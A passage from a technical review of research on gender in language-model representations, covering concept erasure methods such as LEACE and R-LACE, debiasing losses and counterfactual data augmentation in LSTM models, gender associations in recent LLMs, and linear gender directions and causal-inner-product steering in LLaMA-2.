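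Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to protect vectors against every non-linear classifier without damaging them, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that erasers designed for one type of non-linear classifier have not generalised well to others. *Shielded Representations* (2023) projects repeatedly, as INLP does, but takes the directions from the gradients of a neural network probe, so each vector moves in its own direction.

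### What a softmax can recover

Earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, implied that a language model's output layer could not recover an erased concept, because logits are linear in the context vector. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that this claim holds under certain assumptions when there are two labels to choose between, but can fail when there are more.

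Suppose a linear classifier gives each text one of two labels, favourable or unfavourable, and someone tries to guess gender from the label alone. The best they can do is guess one gender for each label. This divides the vectors with a single straight cut, as a linear gender classifier does. If no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors, no one can predict it from the label either.

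A softmax classifier with four labels can recover a two-valued concept even when a linear probe for that concept cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues describe vectors in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a value of the concept. The two values can then have the same average vector, so a linear probe learns nothing. A four-way softmax can still identify the quadrant, which determines the value.

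The same thing can happen with words. In this invented example, the output vectors are (1, 1) for *actress*, (1, −1) for *actor*, (−1, −1) for *duchess* and (−1, 1) for *duke*. Each context vector equals the output vector of the word that best fits the context.

| Context | Context vector | actress | actor | duchess | duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on stage | (1, 1) | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
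| Woman at court | (−1, −1) | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| Man on stage | (1, −1) | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| Man at court | (−1, 1) | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 |

The two contexts about women average (0, 0), as do the two about men, so LEACE would remove nothing. Each word's average logit is also zero for both women and men. Yet the two female words together have a probability of 0.79 in the women's contexts and 0.21 in the men's. The softmax is not linear, so a word with logits of 2 and −2 in two contexts does not have the same average probability as a word with logits of zero in both.

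This arrangement works only because the step from *actor* to *actress* points the opposite way from the step from *duke* to *duchess*. If all gender pairs shared one direction, the women's contexts could favour the female words, and the men's the male words, only if the two sets of contexts differed on average along that direction, and LEACE would detect that difference. A language model's output layer is therefore most likely to leak gender through pairs whose differences are far from parallel.

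Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the idea on BERT's vectors for the biographies, after R-LACE had removed gender. Classifiers that chose between two professions revealed very little about gender. But a softmax classifier trained specifically to reveal gender through the labels it assigned recovered almost all the gender information when it had four to eight labels.

That experiment is a worst case, because its labels no longer had anything to do with professions. A language model's output vectors come from training on ordinary text, and nobody chose them to get around an eraser. But training rewards the model for matching pronouns and nouns to the person a text is about, and GPT-2 has tens of thousands of output vectors, while the experiment needed at most eight. Retraining the output layer on erased vectors would add to the risk, since the new output vectors could adapt to any remaining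 trace of gender. Measuring how much gender information a model leaks requires comparing the probabilities it gives to gendered words before and after erasure.

### Gender within a profession

In the example above, gender is hidden only when the stage and court contexts are mixed. Among the stage contexts alone, the second entry of the vector reveals gender. *Null It Out* mentions the same problem with the biographies, where erasure can hide gender across the whole dataset but leave it readable among the nurses. For two of its experiments, *Null It Out* therefore trained each new probe on members of a single class, such as one profession.

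He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that there is a conflict here. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% surgeons, and that the proportions are reversed for the men. Suppose also that, within each profession, women and men have the same average vector, n for nurses and s for surgeons. The averages for all women and all men are then

women: 0.8n + 0.2s; men: 0.2n + 0.8s

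The two overall averages differ by 0.6(n − s), which is zero only if n and s are equal, and then a linear probe could no longer tell nurses from surgeons. So whenever gender and profession are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must either remove the linear signal for profession or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession.

He and colleagues tested this on vectors for photographs of faces and for chest X-rays. After LEACE, sensitive attributes remained readable within groups for all four models tested on faces. Their own version of LEACE equalises the averages inside each group instead. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the main task, and the leakage within groups stayed close to LEACE's. Even with their version, the sensitive attribute can still be inferred from the task label itself. In the nurse example,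 if the dataset had as many women as men, anyone who knew that a person was a nurse could guess that the person was a woman and be right 80% of the time.

A language model's task is to predict the next word, which is associated with gender in many ways. Equalising the average representations for women and men over a whole corpus may therefore remove part of what distinguishes texts about nursing from texts about surgery, and still leave gender detectable in both.

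### Directions that the model uses

A probe can also find a direction that the model makes little use of. In an informal experiment on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, removing one probe's direction halfway through the network lowered a new probe's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed the model's later text. The model's use of gender changed only after more than five dimensions were removed. Removing a single direction found by R-LACE had a much larger effect. The probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote *she* where *he* was more appropriate.

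This result fits Haghighatkhah and colleagues' account. The probe had found a direction that separated the two groups cleanly, while R-LACE had found one along which they differed more, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.6. The experiment is weak evidence that gender occupies many dimensions. It is better evidence that a probe can separate the groups well and still find the wrong direction to remove.

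Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used a more direct test in a post on the Alignment Forum. The test runs GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". At a chosen layer, it replaces the component of one sentence's vector along the candidate direction with the component from the other sentence, then runs the remaining layers. If the direction carries the information about gender that the model uses, the model's prediction should switch between *pink* and *blue*.

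Directions from ordinary probes did badly. In the middle layers they were hardly better than the difference between the output vectors of *she* and *he*, which worked on simple sentences only at the last layer. The R-LACE direction did well, and partly worked on French sentences, although Fabien had computed it from English ones. A search for the direction that made the replacement most successful did slightly better. Ordinary probes did better on GPT-2 than on GPT-J.

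Fabien acknowledges that a direction carrying gender and several other things would pass the test, because the score doesn't penalise the extra content. Fabien also became less enthusiastic about the search method after further experiments. It worked much less well on web text with swapped pronouns and names, where the simple difference of averages still did reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

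Belrose and colleagues report a similar mismatch for parts of speech in BERT. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction most at layer 11, whereas earlier work had found that linear probes detect parts of speech best in lower layers. How well a probe detects a concept at a given layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on that concept there.

### Turning an erased vector back into text

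In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) examined how erasure changes a text. They turned each biography into a vector, applied LEACE, and used a second model to reconstruct a biography from the result. Reconstruction alone makes the text more predictable, so they compared these biographies with ones reconstructed without erasure. LEACE raised perplexity only slightly, from 18.17 to 18.82, measured with the language model Mistral 7B.

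Human annotators then judged the gender of the person described. Before the intervention, they read 85% of the women's biographies as about a woman and 11% as about a man. Afterwards, they read 26% as about a woman and 66% as about a man, and only 8% were unclear. Linear erasure had made the average vectors for women and men equal but had not produced gender-neutral biographies. The reconstruction model still had to choose names and pronouns, and for most of the women it now chose male ones.

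## Two attempts to balance gender in word-level LSTM models

Removing gender from the word vectors of a trained language model can make its predictions much worse. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing to the word vectors of a model trained on Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128. They attribute the rise to the later layers having adapted too closely to the original vectors. Two papers from 2019 instead balanced gender during training, so that the whole network could adjust. One added a penalty on the vectors, and the other added a penalty on the output probabilities.

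Both papers used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with a memory that carries information across many words. Their models scored whole words rather than tokens.

### A penalty on the input vectors

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained a three-layer LSTM on each of three bodies of text: the Penn Treebank (news and technical prose), WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and a sample of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. They computed a gender subspace from the differences between paired words, keeping enough directions to cover half of the variation. Training then minimised

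prediction loss + λ · (sum of the squared components of neutral words' input vectors along the gender directions)

The weight λ determines how much the penalty counts compared with accurate prediction. Because the vectors change during training, the program recomputed the gender directions at every step.

To see whether the penalty worked, Bordia and Bowman had each model write a million words. For each word w in a text, they computed a bias score,

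bias(w) = log [P(w | female) / P(w | male)]

where P(w | female) reflects how often w occurs within ten words of a female word such as *she*, relative to how common female words are. A score of zero means that w keeps male and female company equally, and a positive score means that it leans female. In the WikiText-2 training text, *manager* scored −1.58, so it occurred about five times as often near male words as near female ones.

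They then fitted a straight line through the scores of all the words:

bias in generated text = β · bias in training text + constant

If β is 1, the words lean as strongly in the generated text as in the training text. If β is 0, they no longer lean, and if it is negative, they lean the opposite way. Bordia and Bowman prefer β to the average size of the scores because the average cannot show what happened to individual words.

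| Weight λ | β, Penn Treebank | β, WikiText-2 | β, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.27 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

At the best weight for each corpus, β fell by between a fifth and just over a third, and perplexity barely rose. With larger weights, most of this reduction disappeared, and on the Penn Treebank β was higher at a weight of 0.8 than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman suspect that the models had become unstable. On CNN/Daily Mail, for example, *designer* scored 0.53 at weight 0.8 and −1.53 at weight 1.0.

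The measurement may also be unstable. Bordia and Bowman also calculated the scores with an unlimited window, in which a neighbour counts for less the further away it is. For the Penn Treebank model at weight 1.0, β was −0.30 with the unlimited window and 0.38 with the ten-word window. The tables contain no margins of error, so a difference of a few hundredths between the scores at two weights is weak evidence of a real difference.

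Even without a penalty, β was well below 1. The models may have weakened the associations in their training text, but chance variation in the scores of rare words also pulls β towards zero. Bordia and Bowman describe their evidence on amplification as mixed.

The score also counts some ordinary English as bias. *Wife* scored −0.92 in WikiText-2, presumably because of phrases like "his wife". The published word lists put *wife* among the male words and *husband* among the female ones. This doesn't harm the gender directions, since reversing a pair only changes the sign of its difference, but it would distort any count that used the same lists.

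Bordia and Bowman also tried the penalty on the output vectors. Penalising input and output vectors together raised perplexity far more than penalising either alone, so they report detailed results only for the input vectors. But even if the input vector for *nurse* has no component along the gender directions, the layers above can still learn to raise the logit of *she* whenever *nurse* appears. Bordia and Bowman acknowledge that the output vectors and other parameters may still pick up bias.

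### A penalty on the output probabilities

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, applied their penalty to the predictions. At each position in the training text, they added to the usual loss a weight λ times

(1/G) · sum over the G pairs of |log [P(female word) / P(male word)]|

Written with context and output vectors, and leaving aside any bias terms, this is

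(1/G) · sum over the G pairs of |c · (u(female word) − u(male word))|

The penalty is zero when the two words in every pair are equally likely. It pushes the probability of *actress* towards that of *actor*, and *congresswoman* towards *congressman*, but doesn't affect whether the model writes about acting or politics. The simplest way to keep the penalty at zero in every context is to give both words in a pair the same output vector, which leaves no gender direction among the pairs.

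Qian and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs on 5% of a collection of *Daily Mail* articles, using 223 word pairs and starting from GloVe vectors. They compared their penalty with Bordia and Bowman's and with *counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA), which Lu and colleagues had introduced. CDA changes the training text rather than the loss, by adding a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), the model is trained on both "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and "the man cleaned the kitchen".

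The table shows four measures. Occupation bias is the average absolute log-ratio between the probabilities of the two words in a pair after a text such as "The doctor is a". Co-occurrence bias is the average absolute log-ratio between the numbers of male and female words near a neutral word in generated text, and its adjusted version corrects for the total numbers of male and female words. The fourth measure is perplexity.

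| Model | Occupation bias | Co-occurrence bias | Adjusted co-occurrence bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.447 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 117.8 |
| Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 1.861 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 114.4 |
| CDA | 0.703 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 118.0 |
| Equalising, weight 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 118.6 |
| Equalising, weight 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 118.7 |
| Equalising, weight 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 121.0 |
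| Equalising, weight 0.5, with CDA | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 118.0 |

An occupation bias of 1.447 means that one word in a typical pair was about four times as likely as the other. At weight 1 this difference disappeared. But occupation bias is the training penalty itself, measured on new sentences, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as designed.

The co-occurrence measures are more independent, though the unadjusted one combines the overall ratio of male to female words with differences between individual neutral words. The model without any intervention produced 1.415 male words for every female one. If every neutral word had male and female neighbours in that proportion, unadjusted co-occurrence bias would be 0.347, even though no neutral word would be more "male" than any other. At weight 1 the ratio was 1.049, which accounts for much of the fall in the unadjusted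 measure from 0.531 to 0.218. The adjusted measure fell less steeply, from 0.282 to 0.153.

At weight 0.1, occupation bias fell by 99%, but adjusted co-occurrence bias fell by only 26%, so equalising paired words did not by itself remove the gender associations of neutral words. One likely reason is that the penalty averages over 223 pairs, so *he* and *she*, which are far more common in real text, count for no more than *congressman* and *congresswoman*. An average of 0.013 would allow *he* to be 18 times as likely as *she* if all the other pairs were equal. The model still wrote 1.463 male words for every female one at this weight, so some common pairs must have remained unequal.

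The penalty also doesn't directly limit the probabilities of neutral words. After a sentence about a woman, the model can make *makeup* more likely than *football*, as long as it makes *he* and *she* equally likely. The penalty doesn't apply to words such as *pregnant*, which have no counterpart of the other gender.

It is harder to tell how much association was left at weight 1. The adjusted figure of 0.153 is close to the 0.149 for CDA, whose training text was symmetrical between the genders. Chance must account for some of both figures, because the measure includes words with barely more than 20 gendered neighbours. Such a word would score more than 0.3 on average even if a coin toss decided the gender of each neighbour.

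Qian and colleagues reran Bordia and Bowman's penalty on the word vectors and tuned its weight, but gender associations still grew stronger. The penalty did worse than no intervention on both occupation bias and adjusted co-occurrence bias. Unadjusted co-occurrence bias improved because the model wrote nearly as many female words as male ones. The penalty also gave the lowest perplexity, which Qian and colleagues attribute to a slight regularising effect, meaning that it may have kept the model from fitting its training text too closely.

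After CDA, one word in a typical pair was still about twice as likely as the other. Qian and colleagues conclude that the model needs a constraint as well as balanced data. That may be right, but the average uses absolute log-ratios, so random errors on rare words raise it instead of cancelling out. The GloVe vectors also brought in gender associations from other text. Combining CDA with the equalising penalty gave the lowest bias, with almost the same perplexity as no intervention.

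### When the text has already fixed the gender

Training for equal probabilities raised perplexity only from 117.8 to 121.0, but perplexity averages over all words, and most words have no gender. Suppose a model gives *she* a probability of 1 and *he* a probability of 0 as the next word, and training then forces it to split the probability evenly. Its loss on that word rises by log 2. If this happened to one word in 26, it would account for the whole increase in perplexity. So if such words make up about 4% of the text, the model could have lost all its ability to predict gender with only this increase.

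The model seems to have lost much of its knowledge of gender. At weight 1, the input vector of each occupation was almost equally far from the two words in every pair, as it would be if *he* and *she* had nearly the same vector. A model with such similar vectors could hardly use the difference between the two words, even when reading a text. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that an LSTM could use this difference. It almost always chose *he* after a sentence about two men and *she* after a sentence about two women, and defaulted to *he* when the evidence was weak.

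In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) argue that *he* and *she* should be about equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because" but not after "The king laughed because". The equalising penalty pushes the two probabilities closer together in both cases. Qian and colleagues suggest a version that takes context into account as future work.

CDA handles this case better. It turns a sentence about a king and *his* crown into one about a queen and *her* crown, so the pronoun still agrees with the noun. But simple swapping can produce sentences such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), or turn Queen Elizabeth into a king.

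To avoid the second kind of error, Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. This version lowered bias in their LSTM by 46%, compared with 85% for simple swapping. They measured bias by comparing the probability of an occupation after openings such as "He is a" and "She is a". The smaller reduction makes sense, because sentences about named people still pair their original genders with their occupations. Simple swapping also raised perplexity less (by 0.24 rather than 0.64), but Lu and colleagues attributed this to chance.

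CDA can weaken knowledge of gender as well. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, gave BERT sentences with a gendered word missing and measured the difference in probability between the most likely male word and the most likely female word. CDA reduced this difference from 36 to 14 percentage points in sentences that gave no clue to gender, which was the aim. But in sentences that did reveal the gender, it also fell, from 58 to 34 points. (The score does not check whether the model favoured the right gender, only how strongly it favoured one.)

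Limisiewicz and colleagues designed a method to erase stereotypes and protect factual gender. They rated words on how strongly they indicate a gender by definition and by stereotype, and estimated how much each rating affected the difference between the probabilities of *he* and *she*. In Llama 3 8B, the method reduced the effect of stereotype from 0.262 to 0.140, but it also reduced the effect of factual gender by more than a third, from 0.333 to 0.209.

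Models that haven't been debiased also choose the wrong pronoun when the text has already established the right one. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts that refer to a technician as *they*, then to a customer as *she*, and then need a pronoun for the technician. The correct pronoun is *they*, the most recent is *she*, and the stereotypical one is *he*. The researchers found evidence of all three influences inside the models, and a combination of the three predicted 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices.

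### Associations in newer models

Today's language models are much larger than these LSTMs, use a different architecture, and go through post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. But they can still be balanced between genders overall while associating particular words with one gender.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared generated text with training text for OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. In a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Before post-training, the model under-represented women slightly more than the data did. After post-training, it over-represented women in most occupations, but less so in those traditionally associated with men.

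Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in stories by ten chat models. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men did in only 5. Yet the ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched human stereotype ratings more closely than it matched US labour statistics.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports that in OLMo 3, a newer model, the odds that a fictional worker was a woman rose at each stage of post-training and ended at 3.14 times those of the raw model. The difference between occupations was much larger. Across all stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times those for a carpenter.

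These studies concern a person's own job. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether a stereotyped word unrelated to the person also affects the model. They build on research into *semantic leakage*, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may say that he drives a school bus. According to *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), earlier studies found leakage in 13 models, and more of it in larger ones.

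One explanation is that the model infers too much about what sort of person likes yellow. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in which Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. All nine models still gave answers closer in meaning to koalas than chance would predict, and four showed this effect more strongly than when the prompt was about a single person.

The gender experiment used 124 stereotyped concepts, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. In the direct condition, for example, someone shops at the store, while in the indirect condition they only walk past it. A control prompt mentions no stereotyped concept. In the indirect condition, female-associated concepts raised the share of answers that gave the person's gender as female from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect condition shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as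 much as the direct condition did.

The researchers also measured the log-odds of a female rather than a male word coming right after the scene. The table shows how far these log-odds moved towards the stereotype, compared with the control, in the four raw models they tested.

| Model | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
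| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender. Bordia and Bowman's score picks up this kind of association because it counts neighbours within ten words, and so treats a woman who shops at a store the same as one who walks past it. Most tests of gender bias attach the stereotype to the person, so they would not detect this association.

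In the indirect condition, female-associated concepts moved the log-odds by 0.81 to 1.02, but male-associated ones by only 0.08 to 0.55, a difference the average does not show. Part of this difference comes from the control prompts, because even neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, moved the log-odds towards female words by 0.11 to 0.23. The prompts were very short, and the nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect could differ in longer texts or in the newest systems.

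## Gender as a direction among the output vectors of LLaMA-2

Qian and colleagues trained a model to make *he* and *she* equally likely, whereas Park, Choe and Veitch studied an already trained model without changing its word vectors. They tested whether word pairs in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 share a gender direction, and whether steering along that direction changes only gender. The model scores 32,000 tokens, each of which has an output vector of 4,096 numbers.

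### Three senses of "linear representation"

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025, 447 of them from that year. The term has different meanings across these papers. In the *subspace* sense, the differences between the output vectors of paired words all point the same way. In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can read the concept from the context vector. In the *intervention* sense, adding a fixed vector to the context vector changes the concept in the output.

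Evidence for one sense may not be evidence for another. In the GPT-2 experiment on erasure, for example, a probe predicted gender accurately from a direction, but removing that direction hardly changed the model's text. Park, Choe and Veitch defined each sense and worked out how they are connected at the output layer.

They start from word pairs. Gender has a direction g among the output vectors if, for every pair,

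u(female word) − u(male word) = k g

where k is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair.

A direction among the context vectors is harder to define, because few texts differ only in the gender of the word that should come next, though "He is the" and "She is the" come close. The definition uses pairs of contexts in which the second makes female words more likely than the first does, without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender. If the differences between the context vectors in all such pairs point the same way, their shared direction is v.

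Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable, since English has *king* and *queen* and French has *roi* and *reine*. The verb endings in *accepts* and *accepting* are not, because no form of the verb has both.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The measurement theorem follows in one step from the softmax formula for the log-odds of two words:

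log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c · (u(queen) − u(king)) = k (c · g)

Since k is positive, the sign of c · g shows which word of a pair is more likely, and g can serve as the weights of a probe. The theorem concerns the gender of the next word, which can be male even in a text about a woman, as in "She is married to the".

For the intervention theorem, let z be the output-vector direction of a separable concept, such as the step from English to French. By definition, moving along v favours female words and leaves the odds of French against English alone, so v · g is positive and v · z is zero. Adding v with strength a then has these effects:

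- the log-odds of *queen* against *king* rise by a k (v · g)
- the log-odds of *roi* against *king* change by a k′ (v · z), which is zero

where k′ is the positive number for the pair *king*/*roi*.

These results determine the odds within each pair but not the pair's total probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a context gives *king* a probability of 0.80, *queen* 0.10, *woman* 0.08 and *man* 0.02, and that steering multiplies the odds of the female word by ten in both gender pairs. The odds of *queen* against *woman* and of *king* against *man* do not change, as the theorem requires for a separable concept like royalty. But the probability of *king* becomes 0.305, *queen* 0.382, *woman* 0.305 and *man* 0.008, so the total probability of the two royal words falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

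### Why ordinary angles mean little

Word pairs give an estimate of g, but steering requires adding v to the context vector. Whether adding g would also work depends on the angles between output vectors, and the model's probabilities do not determine those angles.

The table shows two toy models with invented numbers. The context vector is (2, 1) in model A and (2, −1) in model B.

| Word | Output vector, model A | Output vector, model B | Logit in both models |
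|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| King | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Queen | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |

Model B is model A with every output vector (x, y) changed to (x + y, y) and every context vector (p, q) changed to (p, q − p). The logits are the same in every context, so the two models make identical predictions. But the step from *king* to *queen* is perpendicular to the step from *king* to *King* in model A, and at 45 degrees to it in model B. More generally, multiplying all output vectors by any invertible matrix T and all context vectors by the inverse transpose of T leaves every probability unchanged.

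The shortcut fails in model B because adding the gender step (1, 0) to the context vector raises the logits of *queen* and *King* equally, so it changes capitalisation as much as gender. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the logits of *queen* and *Queen* by 1 and leaves those of *king* and *King* unchanged.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch's remedy is to replace the ordinary inner product of two output vectors x and y with

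⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ M y

and to choose the matrix M so that separable concepts are perpendicular. They call this a *causal inner product*. The same matrix also turns an output direction into a steering vector, v = M g. This vector meets both conditions of the intervention theorem, because (M g) · g is positive and (M g) · z = ⟨g, z⟩ = 0. Word pairs are then enough for steering, with no need for pairs of texts.

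To find M without listing every concept, the researchers make an assumption about the vocabulary. If one draws a token at random, with every token equally likely, how strongly it leans female should be unrelated to how strongly it leans French, and likewise for any two separable concepts. This assumption ties M to the covariance matrix of the output vectors, Cov(u), but leaves one positive number free for each of the 4,096 dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch say that they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They set them all to 1, which gives

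M = Cov(u)⁻¹

For a full set of mutually separable concepts that satisfy the assumption, the free numbers change only the length of each concept's steering vector.

In model B, the inverse covariance turns the gender step (1, 0) into (4, −4), which has the same direction as (1, −1). This calculation works here because the four words contain each combination of gender and capitalisation once. If *Queen* were missing from the vocabulary, the same calculation would give the direction (2, −1), and steering along it would raise *King* relative to *king* half as much as it raised *queen* relative to *king*.

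Real vocabularies don't have a token for every word. LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so the word has no output vector of its own. The tokens for the French words *bas* ("down") and *est* ("east") also serve as pieces of *basalt* and *estuary*, which the researchers say adds a lot of noise to their results.

### Twenty-seven concepts

The experiments cover 27 concepts. Twenty-two come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of related word pairs. Four are pairs of languages, and one pairs a common word with a rarer synonym, such as *bad* with *terrible*. The singular and plural concept has 63 word pairs, gender has 11, and pronoun to possessive has only 4.

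The researchers estimated each concept's direction as the average difference over its word pairs. To test the direction, they left out one pair at a time, recomputed the direction from the others, and projected the left-out difference onto it. They also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 concepts, including gender, the left-out differences lay much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, such as *bus* to *seats*, which has no apparent direction.

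The failure of random word pairs shows that the test can be failed. But real pairs can do better than random ones just by sharing one component, even if the rest of each difference vector points elsewhere. The result is thus closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word2vec, where ten imperfectly aligned pairs shared a dominant direction, than to the exact parallelism in the definition.

Park, Choe and Veitch also computed the causal inner product between every pair of the 27 directions. Most values were close to zero, and most of the exceptions made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

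The researchers were surprised that ordinary inner products gave similar results for LLaMA-2, although they did worse for some concepts. The direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and the English–French direction hardly overlapped with those for other language pairs. In Google's Gemma-2B, ordinary inner products did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still did.

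One test of the measurement sense used a few hundred passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The context vector's inner product with the French–Spanish direction separated the two languages, but its inner product with the gender direction did not. In similar tests on other passages, the concept to detect was always language. So for gender, the measurement claim rests on the theorem and on how nearly parallel the pairs are.

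### King, queen and King

To test the intervention theorem, the researchers had ChatGPT write prompts whose next word should be *king*, and kept 15 for which *king* was LLaMA-2's most likely next word, such as "Long live the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". They then added each concept's steering vector at strengths from 0 to 0.4 and tracked the log-odds of *queen* against *king* and of *King* against *king*.

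The gender vector raised the first and left the second roughly unchanged. The capitalisation vector did the reverse, and the French–Spanish vector changed neither.

The 15 prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because steering at the output layer shifts log-odds equally in every context, so all 15 must show the same shift. The test of each steering vector therefore depends on only two inner products. One should be near zero, but a random direction would also tend to give that result, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. The rise in the odds of *queen* relative to *king* is more informative than the near-zero result.

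The prompts do affect the full list of next words. The table shows the five most likely tokens after "Long live the" as the researchers steered the model towards female.

| Strength | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King | Queen | queen | (blank) |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen | king | King | (blank) |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | (blank) | lady | king |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |

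After steering towards female, *queen* becomes the most likely next word, as intended. But *lady*, *woman* and *women* also enter the top five, and "Long live the women" is no longer about a monarch. Steering raises the probability of many female words at once, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probability taken from *king* all goes to *queen*.

For another prompt, "The prince matured and eventually became the", *woman*, *lady* and *wife* rank second to fourth at the highest steering strength. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", *queen* never ranks first. *Her* ranks first at strength 0.2, and *woman* does from 0.3 upwards. *Her* already ranks fourth without steering, presumably as the first piece of *hereditary*. If so, steering towards female also makes the model more likely to begin *hereditary*, because both uses of *her* share one output vector.

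### Why training produces such directions

The softmax formula does not require *queen* − *king* and *woman* − *man* to be parallel, so training must make them so. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model in which a text and its next word both depend on hidden two-valued concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and giving gender a value determines whether the next word is *king* or *queen*.

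Jiang and colleagues' first explanation concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that, in any of these contexts, the trained model gives the female word the same log-odds over the male word in every pair. Then the vector differences between the paired words all have the same inner product with each context vector, so they can differ from one another only in directions orthogonal to these context vectors. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but the researchers consider it too strict for real language.

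The second explanation concerns contexts that determine the gender. If a text rules out male words, the ideal odds of *king* against *queen* are zero, and no finite vectors can produce the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its loss, therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' vectors. The direction of this difference converges to the one that separates the female contexts from the male ones by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the context vectors, which are the same for every word pair, so the differences of all pairs become parallel.

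If the context vectors train at the same time, the differences between them line up with the differences between words. The proof covers a single concept and a simplified loss, and this last result also assumes that the vectors start perpendicular and equal in length.

The effect appeared in simulations without those restrictions. With three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the average cosine between the word differences for a concept was at least 0.97, as was the average between word differences and context differences. For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared differences between translated sentences with the 27 directions from word pairs. Matching concepts aligned better than others, but their cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

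The theory assumes that every word has one of two values for every concept, so *friend* would have to be male or female. It therefore explains why the differences between gendered word pairs become parallel, but not where neutral words lie.

### Concepts without pairs

Many concepts have no natural word pairs. For example, no word matches *dog* in every respect except being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts and makes the requirement on off-target changes stricter. Steering towards "animal" should not change the odds of mammals against birds, for example, even though these concepts cannot vary independently of "animal".

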